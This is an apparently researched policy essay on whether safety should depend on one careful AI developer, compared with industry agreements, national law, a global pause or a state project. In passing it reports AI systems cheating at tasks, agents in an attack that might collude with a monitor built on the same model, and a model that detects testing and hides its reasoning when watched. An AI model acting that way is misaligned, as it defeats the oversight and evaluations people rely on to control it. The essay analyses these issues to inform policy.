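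An outsider who began by giving each of five American developers a 20% chance of being the most careful could reasonably raise Anthropic's chance well above that and lower xAI's and Meta's. OpenAI belongs closer to Anthropic than to those two because of its access terms and published tests, though the dismissals count somewhat against it. The outsider should be far less confident about whether Anthropic's leaders would give up a large lead for safety, because no developer has yet faced that choice with its whole position at stake.

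## Should the outcome depend on a careful developer at all?

Even if outsiders could be sure that one developer was careful, its care might not be enough to prevent a catastrophe, and its success might leave it with too much power. It might also draw talent and political support away from rules that would bind every developer. These objections apply even if the developer is sincere, so better evidence of its character won't answer them.

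### Is care enough?

Yudkowsky and Soares expect even the most careful developer to fail, because they think nobody can yet build a superintelligence safely. For people who find that too strong, they argue on the *If Anyone Builds It* website that even if today's methods could work, an AI company would almost certainly blunder, because competition often rewards cutting corners. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests for years, and Boeing's managers downplayed known flaws in a flight control system before the 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people, yet both companies are still giants. Yudkowsky and Soares think Anthropic wins praise for restraint because observers are "grading on a curve".

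Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have such a plan (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He considered the risk from present models low.

Amodei thinks developers can change the chance that AI causes a disaster. In his view, the risk depends on how carefully they train a model, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He also expects well-built AI to be one of the best defences against badly built AI. These are good reasons to think care lowers the risk, but they don't show that it can make the risk very small.

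Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, gives a fuller argument in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, published on the blog Windows on Theory in July 2026. He thinks current models show only "bounded misalignment", meaning that a model may cheat at a task or break an obvious rule to finish it, but doesn't secretly pursue an unrelated goal. If so, a second model told to watch the first won't conspire with it, and more monitoring will catch more failures. Barak is optimistic that developers can reduce misalignment as models improve, through investment and good execution rather than new discoveries. He adds that this remains to be seen, and that he can't rule out that more capable models will scheme.

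The attack on Hugging Face makes this harder to rely on. If agents will sacrifice themselves for a group, as Amodei says those agents did, a monitor built from the same model might side with the group too. Testing has also become less informative. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), OpenAI's Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. OpenAI released the model even though its testers had reported that they couldn't judge its safety.

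The case for a careful developer depends on whether alignment is within reach. Suppose, using invented numbers, that if it is, a careful developer has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless one has a 40% chance. If it isn't, either has a 95% chance.

| Chance that alignment is out of reach | Risk if the careful developer wins | Risk if a careless one wins | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
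| 10% | 14% | 45.5% | 31.5 points |
| 50% | 50% | 67.5% | 17.5 points |
| 90% | 86% | 89.5% | 3.5 points |

Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares has little reason to care who wins. But the top row should also worry someone who mostly agrees with Amodei, because 9.5 of the careful developer's 14 points of risk come from the one-in-ten chance that alignment is out of reach. More care by the company can't remove those points. They go away only if nobody builds the system, which one company can't ensure.

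Defenders can reply that a careful developer may be the first to discover that alignment is out of reach, and could then warn everyone. That is a good reason to want such a company, and also to want somebody in place who could act on the warning.

### What if the careful developer wins?

If the strategy succeeds completely, a few unelected people will control the world's most powerful technology. Barak would not call that a good future even if everyone were materially well off. He is wary of safety measures that reduce competition among developers or reserve advanced AI for a chosen few.

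Barak thinks that using AI to build its own successors is among the riskiest uses, and that failures are more likely to go unnoticed when outsiders can't examine the system. The larger version of Karnofsky's strategy could involve both risks, because a company with a lead of several months would use its best systems for its own research while everyone else had weaker ones. In one scenario Barak describes, a serious attack leads the US government to keep new models from the public, so that only AI companies and the security services have them. China starts its own secret programme, rumours spread about what each side has, and one side is tempted to strike while it thinks it is ahead.

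Barak's employer profits from wide access to AI, though he writes that the opinions are his own. Amodei shares some of the concern. He said in November 2025 that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and people making these decisions, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*.

Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, thinks Amodei is sincere but still shouldn't have this power. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that the company will revise them if they get in its way. His best example is the embedded evaluator, a role Amodei compares to that of a bank supervisor. Banks admit supervisors because the government makes them. Without that requirement, Karpf expects the relationship to be closer to Arthur Andersen's with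 Enron, the energy company whose accounts it audited. He thinks an evaluator who sits beside Anthropic's staff, has the same skills and earns a fifth as much will eventually apply for a job there.

Karpf is less convincing when he says that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that a government agency should be able to block or withdraw dangerous models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The rules would cover only developers that train models above a set size and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. A company that mainly wanted to keep newcomers out would not propose exempting small competitors. The rules would still cost Anthropic less than a large rival that has done less testing. Legislators have a reason to write the details themselves,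 since a rule can be good for the public and also convenient for the company that suggests it.

A careful developer also doesn't have to dominate. Karnofsky told Wiblin that when 90% of resources have been on the side of good, that side has usually won, and that several responsible companies could use their AI systems to detect and stop rogue ones. But in most formal models, developers rush more when they have more competitors, so having several careful companies increases the need for something that slows them all down.

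### Why Jacob Coxon left Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked on pretraining at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after four months there. He had joined because the company was known for its work on safety, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal. He found its safety efforts sincere, but came to believe that no company could responsibly build AI with broadly superhuman abilities without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

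Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote in a public explanation quoted at length in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* that many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed what was at stake. People at Anthropic understood it well, he wrote, but "they believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". This is Wasil's fear, described by someone who had worked inside the company most often cast as the careful one. Coxon called it a "hubristic gamble" that nobody should launch from a private company's internal Slack. He hoped American companies would agree to slow down, and thought that preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on making models more capable.

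The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reports that Coxon told Axios he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead. That is part of why he is a credible critic. He left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, and he accused both Anthropic and OpenAI even though he still owns OpenAI shares. He also thought the industry was sometimes too paranoid about OpenAI and China, and that it used that fear to justify pressing on.

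Within five days, Coxon's posts had 169 million views and Amodei had responded that he agreed with him "much more than I disagree" (paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*). The two agreed about the danger but differed over whether a person who sees it should help build the technology.

Coxon's career supports the charge that a careful developer diverts talent. Anthropic's reputation for safety attracted a researcher worried about catastrophe, and he spent his time there on the first stage of making models more capable. He came from OpenAI, so his move didn't add a researcher to the industry, but he might have left the industry sooner without a careful company to join.

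The effect on political support is harder to judge. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to help develop the means to slow automated AI development. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request. Only people inside the industry could have sent such a letter. Semafor's *CEO of Anthropic warns against AI deregulation* reports that Anthropic had also opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws. By June 2026, Anthropic's list of bills it had backed included New York's RAISE Act, which its co-founder Jack Clark had criticised a year earlier.

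But the companies' advocacy doesn't seem to have made AI safety a popular cause. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun attributes the change to the Hugging Face attack, Coxon's posts, and a public that was already angry about data centres. Critics with no AI company behind them also found huge audiences, including Soares on Tucker Carlson's show. Coxon is evidence for both sides. He had authority because he had worked at two leading companies, but he had to leave before he used it in this way.

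### Would it help if Anthropic quit?

Karnofsky objects to calls for a careful company to leave the race, saying its rivals would be delighted. Anthropic makes a similar case for itself in a passage quoted by Lawfare, describing its existence as "a calculated bet" that if powerful AI is coming anyway, safety-focused developers should be at the frontier.

This is a strong argument against quitting alone. A company that left would lose its influence on its rivals and its ability to show the world what frontier models do, and the others would continue. If Anthropic had quit, it also would not have been at the White House in September, when the heads of the leading developers signed a joint commitment.

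The argument doesn't apply to a rule that stops everyone, because no rivals would be left to benefit. Karnofsky, the best-known advocate of a careful developer, accepts this and doesn't think such a developer would be enough. He told Wiblin that he saw no way to reach a low level of risk without government policy playing an important part, since real safety would require getting out of the race and making everyone follow the same rules. He still works on companies' voluntary practices, and is content to improve the situation even if that doesn't make it good.

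### Who would decide instead?

The alternatives differ in who sets the pace, who can enforce it, and what a cheat would gain.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Who enforces | If one party defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| One careful developer | Its leaders | Nobody | Its rivals were never bound, so they gain on it |
| Agreement among companies | The companies | Evaluators and public opinion | The others probably stop complying |
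| Binding national rules | Legislators and an agency | The agency and the courts | A domestic company faces penalties, but a foreign one may be out of reach |
| A halt by all | Governments, by treaty | Each government, with inspection by the others | A hidden defector could overtake everyone |
| A joint or state project | The governments that run it | Those governments, through control of computing power | Another state builds a rival project |

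### Agreements among companies

Companies could agree to slow down much sooner than Congress could make them, but competitors who agree to improve their products more slowly may be breaking the law. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in Northern California, on behalf of a proposed class of all the companies' paying customers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the subscribers argue that Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September, that the heads of the other three developers publicly agreed the same day, and that slower progress would make a subscription worth less.

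The plaintiffs would have to show that the companies made a deal, and endorsing an essay is not the same as agreeing to do what it proposes. Still, the case affects which kinds of restraint a company can safely try. Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'* notes that the plaintiffs object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", not to a company slowing down by itself. If they are right about the law, a careful developer may slow down only by itself, which achieves little, even though an arrangement with its rivals to slow down together could achieve much more. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver covering some conversations about safety. Altman replied that companies needn't wait for an exemption to begin.

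On 29 September, Trump and six executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, an agreement sponsored by the government. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the companies promised internal controls on their models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee all this. They also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

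None of these steps limits how fast a company may develop AI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it provides for neither a government-appointed auditor nor a single method, so each company can choose its own auditor and tests. The accord's main benefit is that Meta and xAI, which had let outsiders see much less than Anthropic or OpenAI, have publicly promised to let someone check their work.

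Altman and Greg Brockman went further on 30 November, hours after Amodei published his ideas for a law. They proposed a limit on how much more intelligent than people AI may become, which society could raise as safety and people's own abilities improved. Developers would also have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each capability threshold. Their reason, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), is that even a perfectly aligned system might slip beyond human control if people could no longer understand it. This goes beyond the usual case for a careful developer, because it implies that a company could solve alignment and still build something too powerful.

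OpenAI has proposed capability limits based partly on perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. At the first threshold, the main test would be whether people can still monitor the model. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes several gaps. The proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the limits or what role governments would play. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture the gains a model makes by reasoning in steps. Outsiders also can't verify the scores OpenAI has published. For now, each company would apply the standard to itself, and a company close to the limit would have good reason to dispute the measurement.

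### Binding rules

Amodei's November essay sets out five principles for a law.

1. Developers must assess the risks of their models.
2. They must test the models and submit to audits.
3. They must admit embedded evaluators with access close to an employee's.
4. They must obey speed limits meant to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. The main one is the 60-to-90-day waiting period for new models, which an agency could extend considerably, according to Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*.
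5. The law must pace the frontier as a whole. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* describes this as a block on development when models pass certain thresholds.

The first three would mostly make companies show what they are doing, and only the last two would directly slow them down. Mowshowitz supports the risk reports and audits but asks who would judge whether a report was good enough and how the tests would be enforced. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the commission could do much more with the powers it already has.

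80,000 Hours compares two ways of slowing companies down by law. With checkpoints, a company may continue until its model shows a dangerous ability, and must then prove that it can control the model. If the tests work, this causes no more delay than safety requires, but Astra's behaviour suggests that the tests are getting worse. A checkpoint may also come too late, because by then the dangerous model exists and somebody could steal it. With a speed limit, the government might cap the computing power used to train any one model. That doesn't depend on safety tests, but a cap becomes less effective as researchers learn to train more capable models with the same computing power.

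A rough estimate suggests that Congress could slow American AI companies before China agrees to anything. The usual argument against this is that a national law can't bind foreign companies, but the danger may be smaller than it looks. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work closely. They learn from the answers of American models, from published ideas and sometimes from stolen secrets. If American companies held each model back for an extra six months, Chinese developers would also wait six months longer to learn from it. Limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the American lead more, but probably wouldn't eliminate it. The estimate supports a limited slowdown much better than an indefinite American halt.

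Congress may not act soon. According to Punto Informatico, a law has better chances in the new Congress, where Democrats will have a majority, but Trump could veto it. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress recommend starting now to prepare the means to slow AI development, while leaving open whether to use them. A bill to do this may be easier to pass, since a legislator can support it without believing that the danger has arrived.

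### A halt, or a government project

Of the arrangements discussed here, only a halt by everyone fully answers Yudkowsky and Soares's objection. They write that companies that feel forced to race should be begging world leaders to end the race. Amodei opposes a pause, partly because authoritarian states might build AI first.

Barak takes the idea of a pause more seriously than most people at AI companies do in public, and his objections are practical. A pause might cover new training, all research, only capabilities research, or wider use of existing models, and each would have different effects. He finds the case for giving alignment research time to catch up more convincing than the hope that society would use the time to adapt. Governments reacted quickly to COVID-19 but slowly to climate change, and AI may be more like climate change. Companies might also compete harder to sell existing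 models until the pause ended. Inspectors would struggle to tell alignment research from capabilities work, and a developer might disguise training as ordinary use of a model. A pause could also protect today's leaders from competitors, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty protected the states that already had nuclear weapons. Barak still wants research on verification and would keep a verified pause as an option.

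Neither the US nor the Chinese government has accepted a slowdown so far. On the day he signed the accord, Trump said that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" and that there would probably be no second place. The Global Times, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper, called Amodei's September plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and keep China out of its governance, according to Alberto, who writes a newsletter on AI. The suspicion has some basis, since Amodei wants to cooperate with China on safety while continuing to restrict its supply of chips. But we can't infer from a newspaper's attack on an American executive what Beijing would accept in negotiations, and the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Reporting incidents is much less than letting each other inspect data centres, but inspections would be hard to start without a channel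 of this kind.

A government could also take over frontier AI development, as Brockman imagined for OpenAI in 2017. That would end commercial competition inside the country and put elected leaders in charge, but it would also give them a dangerous tool. Barak points out that officials told to target a government's opponents can leak, resign or blow the whistle, whereas AI systems might simply obey. A project shared by several countries would spread control more widely, but the United States and China would have to share a technology that Trump describes as having one winner. If they ran separate projects, the two governments could race in greater secrecy than companies do now.

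### Does the strategy get in the way of rules?

A careful developer's evidence and lobbying help the campaign for binding rules, but its competition harms the campaign if it brings dangerous AI closer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a binding law has a 15% chance of passing each year and dangerous AI is three years away. The chance that the law passes in time is about 39%. If the developer brings the danger three months closer, that chance falls to about 36%, and the developer would have to raise the yearly chance to a little over 16% to restore it. If it brings the danger a year closer, it would have to raise the yearly chance to almost 22%.

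A developer that hardly affects the speed of the race can therefore do some good for legislation even if it has only modest influence. One that sets the pace needs a great deal of influence, and has to use it to support laws that would restrict the developer itself. Anthropic has done some of this, but nobody knows how much it has sped up the field or improved the chances of a law.

A company that wants to stay ahead has reason to prefer a waiting period to a ceiling on capability. If every company must wait 60 days before using a new model for research, the leader roughly keeps its lead. Under a ceiling like the one Altman and Brockman propose, the leader would have to stop while the others caught up. A company that values its lead only as a means to safety should accept either rule. If it supported waiting periods but fought every ceiling, outsiders would have reason to think it wanted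 the lead for its own sake.

Restraint by one company will probably get harder as AI does more of the research. 80,000 Hours imagines OpenAI pausing for a month after a competitor has fully automated its research. In that month the competitor might make as much progress as it would in several months at today's pace. A careful developer can stop for a few weeks now without losing the race, but that may soon change. If it wants binding rules to replace its own restraint, it needs them before then.

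A developer could promise to stop if its main rivals stopped too, with inspections to confirm it. If the others refused, it could keep going, so a company that races only because others would race anyway has little reason not to make the promise. The writer Scott Alexander has asked Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. Mowshowitz repeats the request and presumes that Amodei would still be against such a pause, because of AI's benefits and his belief that it can be built safely. If so, Anthropic isn't racing only because its rivals are, and the argument that they would be delighted to see it go explains only part of why it stays. OpenAI has written that it would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier developer should be willing to say the same. It hasn't said what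 evidence would make it stop, or whether it would stop first.
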